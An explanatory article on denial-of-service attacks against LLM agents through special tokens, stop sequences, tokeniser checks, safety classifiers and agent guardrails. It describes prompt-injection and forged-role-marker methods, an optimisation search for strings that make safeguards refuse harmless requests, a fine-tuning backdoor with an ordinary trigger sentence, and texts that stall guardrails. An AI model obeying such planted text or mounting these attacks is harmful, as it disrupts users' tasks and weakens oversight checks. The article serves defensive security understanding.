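# Denial-of-service attacks on LLM agents through special tokens and stop sequences

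## What are special tokens and stop sequences, and what do they do in an agent?

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service unusable, for instance by crashing it or keeping it too busy to answer. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to an unusual form of this attack. The software around a model uses certain short strings as control signals, for example to mark the end of an answer or a change of speaker. Anyone can type these strings. If one appears in a web page or an email that the model processes, the software may treat it as a real signal, which can make the request fail or cut the answer short.

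An agent is a model that a program equips with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and calls repeatedly until a task is done. Agents are the most exposed to these attacks because they read a lot of text that neither their user nor their developer wrote. According to *Token Injection* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk, a single prompt made up only of control tokens can crash a whole service, and such tokens can also interrupt a chat while the server keeps running.

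### From text to numbers

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. A token is often a word or part of one. In an example from the documentation of tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokeniser, "hello world" becomes 31373 and 995. The model uses the sequence so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

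Nearly all entries in the vocabulary stand for ordinary text, but a few, called special tokens, mark structure such as the end of a text, a change of speaker, or the place where an image goes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the end-of-text token is number 50256.

A special token usually has a spelling too, a string of characters by which programmers refer to it, and this is where the trouble starts. The tiktoken documentation shows that the spelling of the end-of-text token can turn into the single number 50256 or into seven ordinary numbers, which stand for brackets, bars and fragments of words. Both versions decode to exactly the same characters. By design only 50256 carries the meaning "the text ends here"; the other seven are just a passage with odd punctuation. (By default tiktoken produces neither and raises an error.)

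The tokeniser's settings determine which version the model gets. Many tokenisers keep the spellings of special tokens in a separate table and search the text for them before ordinary splitting begins (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026, *Nameless Tokenization*). The tokeniser replaces each match with the reserved number, and the table doesn't record who wrote the matching characters. The request and the audit log don't help to distinguish the two cases afterwards, because they show the same string in both (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Same Bytes, Different Authority*).

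### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" in an application that runs gpt-oss, a family of models whose prompt format OpenAI has published. The application sends the question as a message with the role "user". A chat template, the model's fixed pattern of special tokens and text, then converts the message into this sequence: a start token (200006), the word "user", a token that separates header from content (200008), the question, and an end-of-message token (200007). The template then adds another start token and the word "assistant", and leaves this new message open.

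The prompt ends with the opening of an assistant message so that the model writes an answer. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so without that opening it may carry on writing the user's question. The guide also shows two models built on the same base model that use different markers for the speakers. A string that disrupts one may therefore have no effect on the other.

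In OpenAI's example, the model first writes some reasoning in a separate channel, then the answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", as eight ordinary tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The ninth token, 200002, is the end token. When it appears, the inference server, which is the software that runs the model, stops generating. The server turns the tokens back into text and normally drops the special ones, so the user sees "2 + 2 = 4." without the end token. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, drops special tokens by default.

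A model ends its answer by predicting an end token. At each step this token has some probability, and anything in the prompt that raises or lowers that probability can shorten or lengthen the answer. The server checks only the tokens that the model generates, so an end token in the prompt doesn't trigger a stop through this check. To cut an answer short this way, an attacker has to get the model to generate the token.

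### Stop sequences, the output cap and the finish reason

Developers can also set their own stop sequences, which are strings that halt generation as soon as they appear in the output. In an example on OpenAI's help page, the prompt steers the model towards "Hello world", the developer has set "world" as a stop sequence, and the application gets back "Hello". The API removes the stop sequence from the answer and accepts up to four stop sequences per request.

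The server detects a stop sequence by comparing text and an end token by comparing token numbers. vLLM has separate settings for strings and token numbers. If the output spells out an end token in ordinary letters, it does not trigger the check for that token's number. A stop sequence can match any tokens that spell it, even when the model is only quoting something. Not every model supports stop sequences. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 rejects requests that contain the `stop` parameter.

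If the model never produces the end token and no stop sequence matches, the answer is cut off when it reaches the output cap, a maximum number of tokens per answer. The default cap in vLLM's sampling settings is 16 tokens, barely a sentence, but agent developers often allow many thousands. The context window also limits the answer's length, because it is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting the prompt and answer together.

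The application learns which rule applied from the finish reason, a field in the response. OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for one of its APIs, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* list these values, among others:

| Why generation ended | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished by itself | `stop` | `end_turn` |
| A stop sequence matched | `stop` | `stop_sequence` |
| The answer hit the output cap | `length` | `max_tokens` |
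| The model called a tool | `tool_calls` | `tool_use` |
| A filter or safeguard intervened | `content_filter` | `refusal` |
| The context window was full | no separate value | `model_context_window_exceeded` |

The first two rows matter most here. OpenAI returns the same value whether an answer ended naturally or was cut short by a stop sequence, so the field alone can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic uses separate values and also reports which sequence matched. However, a refusal from Anthropic's safety classifiers arrives as a successful response with no error code, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

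### The agent loop

In a chatbot, the model's answer goes to a person, who can see if it is broken. In an agent, it goes to the harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds the results back. Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the prompt, and the model either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

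Special tokens and finish reasons control this process. When gpt-oss calls a tool, its output ends with a call token (200012) instead of the usual end token. The server stops, and the harness has to distinguish the two endings correctly. The shortest loop in Anthropic's documentation runs the tool and continues if the finish reason is a tool call, and otherwise returns the response as final. It therefore treats a truncated answer or a refusal as a finished job. Anthropic tells developers on the same page to check for the other finish reasons, but a loop copied only from the short example omits those checks.

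A tool result enters the prompt much like the user's question does. For a weather query, the OpenAI format puts a start token and the tool's name first, then the result ("sunny", 20 degrees), then an end-of-message token. The template adds the markers around text that comes from outside. In Bolin's example, the model asks for the contents of a project's README file, which in an open-source project may well have been written by a stranger. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt contains the previous one in full, so the stranger's text stays in the prompt for the calls that follow.

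In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system changes what a model does by planting text in material it will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Denial of service through control strings only partly overlaps with indirect prompt injection. The planted text sometimes works by influencing the model, but it can also crash the tokeniser or cause a filter to reject the request, without influencing the model.

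Developers give models some protection against planted instructions by training them to give different weight to different roles. OpenAI's format ranks tool results lowest, below the system, the developer, the user and the assistant. This ranking depends on the markers that show each role, and each marker has a spelling that can appear in ordinary text. According to Zhan and colleagues, when a tool result contains that spelling, a common serving stack such as vLLM passes it to the model as the marker's reserved number. Text on a web page can then close the tool message that contains it and open what looks like a system message. Token injection means placing the spelling of a special token in input so that software treats it as the real token.

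### Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection

Web developers faced a very similar problem decades ago. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and careless websites built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the data early and add a command, such as one that deletes a table. In August 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argued in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that tokenisers repeat this mistake when they look for special tokens in their input. In his example, which used the default settings for Llama 3, Meta's open model, the tokeniser found the spelling of the end-of-text token in an ordinary string and inserted the real token, number 128001. Karpathy guessed that about half of the code in use had bugs of this kind.

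The comparison holds well for the software, because control and data travel through one channel and the tokeniser cannot distinguish a marker written by the template from one typed by a visitor. Karpathy suspected that the standard function for applying a chat template would avoid the problem. Simon Willison (2024), who shared Karpathy's post in the blog entry *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, expected the same but asked for confirmation. Two years later, Yang and colleagues audited 256 popular chat tokenisers in their default settings and found that the function rarely helps. Every tokeniser turned the spelling of a control token in a user's message into the reserved number, and 99.6% still did so through the template function. The audit covers tokenisers, not finished products, and some products presumably filter their input first.

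The comparison with SQL injection is looser for the model itself. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. Karpathy similarly advised adding special tokens only through separate code and encoding everything else as ordinary text. But while a database doesn't act on text it receives this way, a model may still react to ordinary text that looks like a marker. David C's explanation is that models only predict the next token and have no separate internal categories for instructions and data.

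Experiments partly support him. Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in user-supplied text and counted how often five models followed it. The models followed it 62.4% of the time with no marker in front, 99.9% with a forged change of speaker in real special tokens, and 92.8% with the same characters as ordinary tokens. Even with misspelled markers, the rate was 93.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from how the text looked. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports similarly that the models it examined internally represented text in the style of a user as the user's, even when the tags around it marked it as tool data.

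Zhan and colleagues got rather different results on InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls an attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. On three of four model families, encoding the forged markers as ordinary text reduced the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points because the model inferred the forged turn from its text while reasoning. With reasoning suppressed, the reduction grew to 50 points.

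These results conflict less than they seem to. The prompt in the first experiment did nothing to resist the attack, so plain text already worked most of the time and using the reserved number could add little. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, using the reserved number made a large difference on two of the five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell to 4.1% for the plain instruction and 50.0% for the forged turn in ordinary tokens, but the same turn in real special tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time.

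All of these experiments measure whether a model follows a planted instruction, not whether a service stays up. For denial of service, the SQL comparison probably fits best where conventional software looks for the control string, since a tokeniser or a server either finds it or does not. Text without special tokens may be enough for an attack that depends on the model ending its answer early or never ending it.

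## Where can a special string break an agent, and why does the failure last?

When an agent opens a web page that contains a control string, the harness adds the page's text to the prompt and sends it to a model provider. There a safeguard checks the text for forbidden content, and the text then passes through the tokeniser, the inference server and the model. Other software checks the answer for stop sequences before it returns to the harness. The string can cause a failure at any of these six points.

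### Six points of failure

Products differ in their design, so the table gives typical cases.

| What fails | What the user sees | What the attacker must control | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser or API | An error before the model runs | Any text that enters the prompt | Usually one conversation |
| Inference server | Failed requests or timeouts, because the server has crashed or hung | Text or settings in a request that reaches the server | Everyone on that server |
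| The model's own ending | An empty, cut-off or endless answer | Text that makes the end token more or less likely | One conversation, though an endless answer can also slow down others |
| Stop-sequence matcher | An answer that breaks off with a normal finish reason | Text that the model will repeat in its answer | One conversation |
| Safeguard | A refusal | Any text that the safeguard checks | Usually one conversation |
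| Harness parser | A lost tool call, or an unfinished task that counts as finished | Text that the model will repeat in its answer | One task |

The tokeniser, the server and many safeguards process the string before it reaches the model. An attacker only has to get the string into the prompt, however well the model resists manipulation.

The other failures depend on the model's output. For example, a stop sequence in a web page has no effect until the model quotes it. Harnesses that search the output for markers, such as the delimiter between the model's reasoning and its final answer, can have a similar weakness. If the model quotes this delimiter from a page, the harness may split the answer in the wrong place and discard part of it.

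Conventional software usually handles the same input the same way, so a tokeniser that rejects a string once will reject it again. A model's output often varies between runs, so a string that cuts one answer short may not affect the next.

The symptom alone is often not enough to identify the cause. An empty answer can occur because the model produced the end token immediately, or because the harness wrongly classified the whole answer as reasoning and discarded it.

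### Who can carry out such an attack?

Anyone with an account can type a control string into a chatbot. If the string only ends that person's own conversation, it doesn't harm anyone else. It becomes an attack on other users when it takes down a server they share, or keeps the server so busy that their requests have to wait.

To disrupt a particular person's agent, an attacker must be able to put the string in something the agent will read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, calls this ability resource control. The victim is often the application's user.

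The operator of a tool is in a stronger position than the author of a web page, who usually has to guess which model will read it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks through a malicious or compromised tool that an agent already uses. The attacker needs no password or access to the victim's computer, only control over the text that the tool returns. In one attack, the tool returns more and more text, and the attacker takes each further call as a sign that the text is still below the victim's limits. This attack is meant to run up costs, but an operator could probably test control strings in the same way, by returning a different one each time and noting when the calls stop.

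### The difference from hijacking

Attackers can also use special tokens to hijack an agent, making it carry out their task instead of the user's. Yang and colleagues forged changes of speaker for this purpose in their experiments. Vassilev and colleagues classify hijacking as an attack on integrity, because the agent keeps working but does the wrong thing. In a denial-of-service attack, the agent stops working or its answer never arrives in usable form.

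A defence against hijacking can make denial of service easier. For example, tiktoken by default raises an error that prevents a web page from forging a change of speaker, but if the harness doesn't handle the error, the same page stops the agent.

### How NIST and OWASP classify these attacks

Vassilev and colleagues write that indirect prompt injection can threaten availability, integrity or privacy. They describe availability attacks that use planted instructions to make the model perform a long task before it answers, or to forbid it from using a certain tool, such as web search. They also describe "disruptive output formatting", where the model might replace letters with lookalikes, so that the next API call fails, or begin every sentence with the end-of-text token, which leaves the answer empty.

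That last example is the only one in the category that involves a special token. All of the examples come from one earlier study and depend on the model following an instruction. A string that crashes a tokeniser harms availability just as much, but it matches none of the listed techniques and is closer to an ordinary software bug.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the main risks of LLM applications in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. The entry closest to availability is "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth place to sixth, though none of the ten has availability in its title. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, this entry covers applications that allow excessive use of the model, which attackers can exploit to disrupt the service, run up costs or copy the model.

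Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for agents, traces this entry to "model denial of service" in the 2023 list. The 2025 edition broadened it to include costs. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the main concern in the 2026 edition is cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. The recommended controls include spending caps and limits based on token counts.

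Excessive consumption describes an endless answer well, but most of the other failures badly. A rejected request or an empty answer uses less computation than a normal one, so a spending cap won't catch it. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the previous version of the entry, attacks that disrupt a service, drain its budget or copy its model all depend on users being able to run the model excessively and without control. But one short prompt can cause a crash without excessive use.

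Some of the remaining failures arguably belong elsewhere on the list. "Improper output handling", now in tenth place, covers software that uses a model's output without checking it properly. A harness that treats a quoted marker as a real one makes this kind of error.

### Why a retry often fails too

Each prompt normally repeats the earlier tool results, so the harness resends a harmful string in a tool result with every later call. By Zhang, Xia and colleagues' formula, if an agent makes N calls and receives a tool result of T tokens after each one, tool results add N(N − 1)/2 × T tokens to its total input. With 50 calls, that is 1,225 × T tokens, of which only 49 × T are new. The first tool result appears in all 49 later prompts.

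A string that always causes an error needs to appear only once to make a conversation unusable. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through 20 emails, and the seventh contains a string that the API rejects. The harness adds the email to the history and calls the model, and the API returns an error. The harness waits a few seconds and tries again. Retrying makes sense when the server is busy, but here the harness sends the same history and gets the same error. If the user types "continue", the harness adds that word after the email and sends everything again, so the request still fails. The conversation stays unusable until someone removes the email from the history or returns to a point before it was added.

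Retries work better against intermittent failures. Suppose the string spoils 5% of calls, independently of one another, and the task needs 50 more calls. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the harness retries each spoiled call once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance of completing the task then rises to 0.9975⁵⁰, or about 88%. Real calls are probably less independent, because the retry uses the same prompt. The harness also has to notice the failure, which is hard when a truncated answer has a normal finish reason.

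Deleting old tool results would remove the string, but agents often need those results. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested models from two providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. The agents completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider when the history was deleted, compared with 10 for one provider and 11 for the other when it was compressed.

The experiment measured costs and did not test whether compression would remove a control string. That probably depends on the compression method. The researchers' program compressed the history by fixed rules, without calling the model. Some harnesses instead ask the model to summarise the conversation, which means sending it the harmful string again, so the summary request may fail for the same reason as the original task.

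### Memory and other agents

A new conversation starts with an empty history, but the string may come back through notes that some agents save between sessions or passages they retrieve from a document store. Invicti notes that an injection in such a store affects every later session that reads it. OWASP (2025) includes "memory and context poisoning" in a separate top ten for agents.

These warnings mainly concern text that changes an agent's behaviour, but a control string in a memory file could be even harder to remove. If the harness loads the file into every prompt and the API rejects the string, every new session fails at its first call. The agent can't delete the string, because it would need a successful call to do so. A string in a document store causes a more confusing fault, since only questions that retrieve the affected passage fail.

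A string can also travel from one agent to another. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that spreads like a computer worm by instructing an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. This works only if the model obeys the instruction. Spreading a control string depends less on obedience, because an agent may copy the string just by quoting a document that contains it.

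An agent that fails as soon as it reads the string can't pass it on, so the string most likely spreads between agents whose models use different special tokens. The first agent's model treats the string as ordinary text and quotes it in a report. The second agent's software then treats it as a control signal and fails. Investigators will probably start with the second agent, although the string entered through the first. A memory file can cause the same problem if one model saves the string there as ordinary text and the user later switches to a model with different special tokens.

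Sometimes an agent passes on the effect of a special string without the string itself. If a harness accepts an empty security review as complete, the next agent may conclude that the review found no problems. Another entry in OWASP's list for agents, "Cascading failures", covers false signals that spread through automated pipelines in this way.

### One bad document among 1,000

In a queue, one document that fails can block all the documents behind it. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 documents in order, and the tenth always fails. If the program keeps retrying the tenth document, it never reaches the last 990. If it sets that document aside after a few attempts, it finishes the other 999.

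The position of the bad document matters only if it blocks the queue. If it is in position k, the agent finishes k − 1 documents before the queue blocks. For a random position in a queue of 1,000, that is 499.5 documents on average. An attacker who can choose the position will want an early one, and could get it by, for instance, submitting the first job application of the day.

The figure of 999 applies when each document gets its own conversation. If the agent reads them all in one conversation, the text of the tenth document stays in the prompt after the queue moves on, so the eleventh fails as well. The program then also has to remove the bad text from the conversation history.

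When a server crashes, many queue systems give its unfinished job to another server. This is useful after a hardware fault, but if the document caused the crash, the job can crash one server after another.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often these failures happen. The closest thing to a count is *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, in which Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 user-reported bugs in three coding agents by root cause (2,343 in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI). They read the bug reports and the discussions below them to determine each cause, but their list of causes has no category for special tokens or stop sequences.

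The closest categories are small. The researchers attributed 74 bugs (1.9%) to malformed input and 16 (0.4%) to content filters that interfered with a task. Invalid or blocked requests were the symptom in 37 bugs (0.9%). Most of these may have nothing to do with control strings. Relevant cases could also be in other categories, such as the 325 bugs (8.4%) in which an API rejected a request because of its structure or parameters, or the 29 (0.8%) that involved infinite loops or recursion.

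The study's design also makes it hard to estimate how many people such bugs affect. The researchers included only closed reports and removed duplicates, so a bug that stopped thousands of users counts once. Users would see a crash on the provider's side as an outage, so it might not appear as a bug in the coding tool.

For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, according to Respan. Its ten categories don't separate control strings from other causes, so the data don't show how many incidents control strings caused. There is better evidence that agents are vulnerable to denial of service in general. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite AgentDoS, a project that tested 20 open-source agents with automatically generated inputs and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Those vulnerabilities let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources, which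 is a much broader class than failures caused by control strings.

Anyone could easily make a rough first estimate by searching the reports in Zhang, Dai and colleagues' published data for the spellings of common special tokens. The search would probably find a disproportionate number of developers who build software for language models, since their files contain these strings for innocent reasons.

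## Which strings make a service refuse a harmless request?

A tokeniser may reject text that contains the spelling of a special token, and a safeguard may reject text that looks dangerous. Developers add both checks to stop attacks, but the checks also block harmless requests, and an attacker can trigger them on purpose.

### Why tiktoken raises an error

tiktoken's default error appears at the first special token spelled out in a text, even if the text is only a tutorial that quotes it. Developers can change this setting separately for each token.

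OpenAI made the error the default for safety. Special tokens unlock abilities in a model, such as filling a gap in the middle of a program, and someone who slips them into a prompt may be able to trick the model. An error forces the developer to decide how the program should treat such text, which is a clear advantage over tokenisers that insert the real token by default.

Many developers never see the error while testing because ordinary test data contains no special tokens. The program works until someone gives it text that does, such as a chat log or an article about language models. Python then raises a `ValueError`, its standard error for an unsuitable value, and the program stops unless it catches the error. Even a program that catches it can't easily distinguish it from other `ValueError`s. In May 2024, Willison asked on GitHub for tiktoken to use a separate error type for this case.

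LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, had this problem in 2023. LangChain's code change *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI* describes how an application for answering questions about a collection of documents failed with tiktoken's error when the text contained the end-of-prompt token. At the time, LangChain gave developers no way to adjust tiktoken's settings.

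The function that failed encodes text only to count its tokens, then discards them. The tokens never reach a model, so a special token couldn't have done any harm there, and the check stopped the application without protecting anyone. Encoding the special token's string as ordinary text would have made the count wrong by a few tokens at most.

The 2023 change lets developers pass their own settings to tiktoken but keeps the old defaults, which were still in LangChain 0.3. According to LangChain's reference documentation, the defaults also apply to its text splitter, which cuts documents into pieces of a set number of tokens. If developers split strangers' documents this way without knowing about the setting, one document can halt the whole job.

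### Requests that fail at the provider

When an application sends text to a provider's API, the provider runs the final tokeniser, so the application's developer can't switch off the tokeniser's checks. A user of OpenAI's API reported in the forum thread *Failed to generate output due to special tokens in the input* that a request had failed with code 400, the standard web code for an invalid request. The program had worked a few days earlier, and the user had no control over the input.

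The error message didn't include the offending string, and the fields for the error code and affected parameter were empty. A program could recognise this failure only by the English wording of the message, which makes it hard to write a harness that finds and removes the bad document.

The error message can also be misleading. In *Model fails to generate after generating special tokens, and returns incorrect error*, a user asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to correct a Python file. The file contains several change-of-speaker markers because its code builds prompts for a different model. The API returned a valid answer when the output was capped at 357 tokens or fewer, but with a higher cap it returned the error about special tokens in the input.

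Since the API accepted the same input with a lower cap, the input alone can't explain the failure. The user had set the temperature, which controls the output's randomness, to 0, so the model presumably wrote nearly the same answer each time and failed at the same place. The last tokens before the failure also appear in the prompt, so the model was most likely copying the file into its answer when it reached one of the markers. If so, a request to summarise the file might succeed while a request to correct it fails, and a developer who takes the message literally will look for the fault in the wrong place.

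### Coding agents that stop at a file

Coding agents read whatever is in a project, including files that the user has never opened. quan-ngo-ts, in *[Bug][Severe]: Disallowed special token found* reports that Auggie, Augment Code's command-line agent, stopped when asked to view some of an AI project's source code, which contained an end-of-message token. The failure is easy to reproduce by creating a file that contains the token and asking Auggie to view it. The explanation appears in the process log.

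This report, number 90 in Auggie's public list of issues, has no assignee and no linked fix. It concerns version 0.17.0, released on February 26, 2026, according to Augment Code's *Auggie CLI 0.17.0 Release Notes* (2026). Auggie had reached version 1.2.3 by late November, according to Augment Code's *What's New* (2026), so the bug may be gone by now. The report contains the token, so a developer who asked the affected version to read it and fix the bug would probably have stopped the agent again.

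A user of Sourcegraph, another maker of coding tools, got an error with the same wording while working on a repository that teaches how language models work. In the forum thread *Disallowed special token found*, one person replied that the error is an intentional guardrail against prompt injection. A later post suggests escaping the tokens instead, as web pages do with characters that have a special meaning in HTML. Since the wording is identical, both products may rely on the same component, perhaps a provider's API, but neither discussion identifies it.

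Sometimes the user's own software adds the string. In the GitHub issue *Error: special tags are not allowed as part of the prompt*, users of a tool that runs Code Llama, Meta's coding model, couldn't find any special tags in their prompts. The tags came from Continue, the editor extension that passed their prompts to the model. One user fixed the problem by replacing a line of code with an empty list.

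None of these reports involves an attacker, but the Auggie report shows that anyone able to get a file into a project, for instance by contributing to an open-source library, could have stopped that version of the agent whenever it opened the file.

### Short text that makes a safety classifier refuse

A tokeniser compares characters, so it's easy to work out which strings it will reject. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) showed that adding a few odd words to a harmless question is often enough to make a safeguard reject it, even though safeguards are supposed to judge what a text means.

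The attacks mainly targeted Llama Guard, a family of open models from Meta that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. They also targeted three chat models that refuse unsafe requests themselves: Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The attacker wants the safeguard to reject safe requests, whereas most research on safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which get dangerous requests past them. Let f(m) be 0 if the safeguard passes a request m and 1 if it rejects it. The attacker looks for one short text a such that f(m + a) = 1 for as many different safe requests m as possible.

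To find such a text, the researchers' program starts with an openly dangerous request, which the safeguard rejects anyway, and changes it step by step. It gives each candidate a score, where lower is better:

score(a) = average of −log P("unsafe" | m + a) + w₁ × length(a)² + w₂ × similarity(a, a₀)

One term is an average over a set of safe requests, and it falls as the safeguard's confidence that they are unsafe rises. The other two terms, weighted by w₁ and w₂, penalise long texts and texts that still resemble the dangerous request a₀ that the search started from. The search ends with a short, mostly meaningless string that a person might overlook.

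If the program has access to the safeguard's internal values ("white-box"), it can calculate which token to replace. Otherwise ("black-box"), it swaps and deletes words at random and checks the responses. The researchers tested the resulting attack texts on safe requests not used in the search, including general questions, programming tasks and logic problems. The table shows the share of these requests that each safeguard rejected for each position of the attack text.

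| Safeguard | Access | At the end | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
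| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The last column is probably the most relevant for agents, because someone who writes a web page usually can't choose where it will appear in a prompt. There, each new version of Llama Guard did worse than the one before. Blocking suspicious words doesn't help much. When the researchers restricted the attack text to English words and banned a list of toxic ones, the text for Llama Guard 3 grew from about 40 to 49 characters but still caused 97.6% of requests to fail when placed at the end.

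There are two reasons to expect lower success rates against real agents. The attack worked better on short requests, and an agent's prompt can be far longer than the 100 to 3,000 characters tested. The researchers also assume the attacker can change the user's prompt template, for example by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. Someone with that much access could break the application in simpler ways, although an unexplained refusal is harder to trace than a deleted file. The researchers mention compromised agents as another route but don't test text that arrives in a tool result.

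GPT-4o resisted the attacks much better than Llama Guard 3, even though the search method was the same for both. The researchers suggest that nonsense words influence GPT-4o less because it reasons in steps. This explanation looks doubtful, since GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning phase. It is also a much larger model than Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and that could matter just as much. Attack texts made for Llama Guard 3 caused 65.8% of requests to fail on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o, so an attacker can't assume that a text developed on an open safeguard will work on a commercial model.

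Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two existing defences against the white-box attack. One randomly changes the input to try to break the attack text, and the other adds a protective text of its own. Both made the attack less successful, but they also made the safeguard less accurate when there was no attack. In the worst cases, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones.

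### An ordinary sentence as a trigger

An attacker who can influence a model's training can choose any trigger string. Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on their own examples. Half of the examples paired a safe question with a normal answer, while the rest put a trigger sentence before the question and gave a refusal as the answer. The trigger was a polite, ordinary request of the kind that many prompt templates contain.

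After training on 20 such examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests that began with the trigger sentence. After training on 10 examples with no trigger sentence, it refused 57.4% of all safe requests, which the operator would notice much sooner. GPT-4o was again more resistant, refusing 12.5% with the trigger and 2.3% without.

This attack requires access to the training data, through an insider or a poisoned dataset that someone else downloads, and few attackers have that access. But if the attack succeeds, inspecting prompts is nearly useless as a defence, because the trigger contains no special token, toxic word or strange spelling. Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who see many failed requests to check the whole chain by hand.

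### Guardrails that take too long to decide

Agents need a different kind of safeguard from chatbots because they take actions. Many now have a guardrail, a language model that reads the agent's history and its next proposed action, writes an analysis, and then allows or blocks the action. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code use these guardrails to approve actions automatically, according to *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent has to wait for the verdict before every action, so a slow guardrail can stop it as effectively as a refusal.

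Zhou and colleagues wrote texts that make the guardrail's analysis much longer. The texts imitate the structure of a safety review, which the guardrail works through as if it were part of its own task. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, this made the analysis 27.7 times as long, while six earlier methods made it at most 1.2 times as long. Earlier attacks of this sort planted a difficult puzzle for the model to solve, but guardrails mostly ignore puzzles because their task is to inspect the text, not to follow its instructions.

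The attacker in this study needs less access than the one who alters prompt templates. They only have to put text on a web page, in a repository or in a message that an agent will read. They don't know the guardrail's model or instructions and can at most observe delays. The researchers developed their texts on one open guardrail, TS-Guard-8B. In each of up to 15 rounds, a program kept the five best candidates and had GPT-5.2 write five variants of each. The researchers then tested the texts on eight models, including TS-Guard-8B. Depending on the model and the test, the analysis became 13 to 63 times as long.

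The researchers also measured how uncertain the guardrail was about each next token during such an analysis. Its uncertainty averaged 0.264 bits in normal analyses and 0.132 bits in the extended ones, where its attention to the headings in its own output was also 9.6 times as high. These results fit the researchers' explanation that the model has stopped evaluating the action and is filling in a form, with each completed heading prompting the next.

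They then attacked complete agents. In one experiment, a web agent had to complete ten tasks in a test shop, such as searching for a product or checking out. They put the attack text in a part of the page that people can't see but the guardrail reads. The average time per step rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. Checkout was the worst case, taking almost 22 minutes for 15 steps.

A developer can set a time limit for the guardrail, but must then decide what happens when it expires. With a 30-second limit and a rule to block the action, the guardrail blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of the ten tasks, compared with five without an attack. With a rule to allow the action, the agent completed six tasks, but it filled in payment details and placed an order while ten guardrail checks timed out. Ten tasks are too few to draw much from the difference between three, five and six.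 The 34 blocked actions are better evidence that a time limit can make a slow guardrail refuse actions.

When a length limit cuts off a guardrail's analysis before the verdict, the system must either block the action or allow it. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that control a desktop computer, gives its verdict in a fixed format at the end of its analysis. If the program that reads the analysis finds no verdict, it can treat the action as unsafe. In another experiment, a guardrail that had used up its limit let malicious content through, because the system allowed anything without a clear verdict.

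The attack can also affect agents that never read the text. Zhou and colleagues used LangGraph, a framework for connecting several agents, to build a system in which four agents shared one guardrail. While one check took more than 12 minutes, the other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work in the same time.

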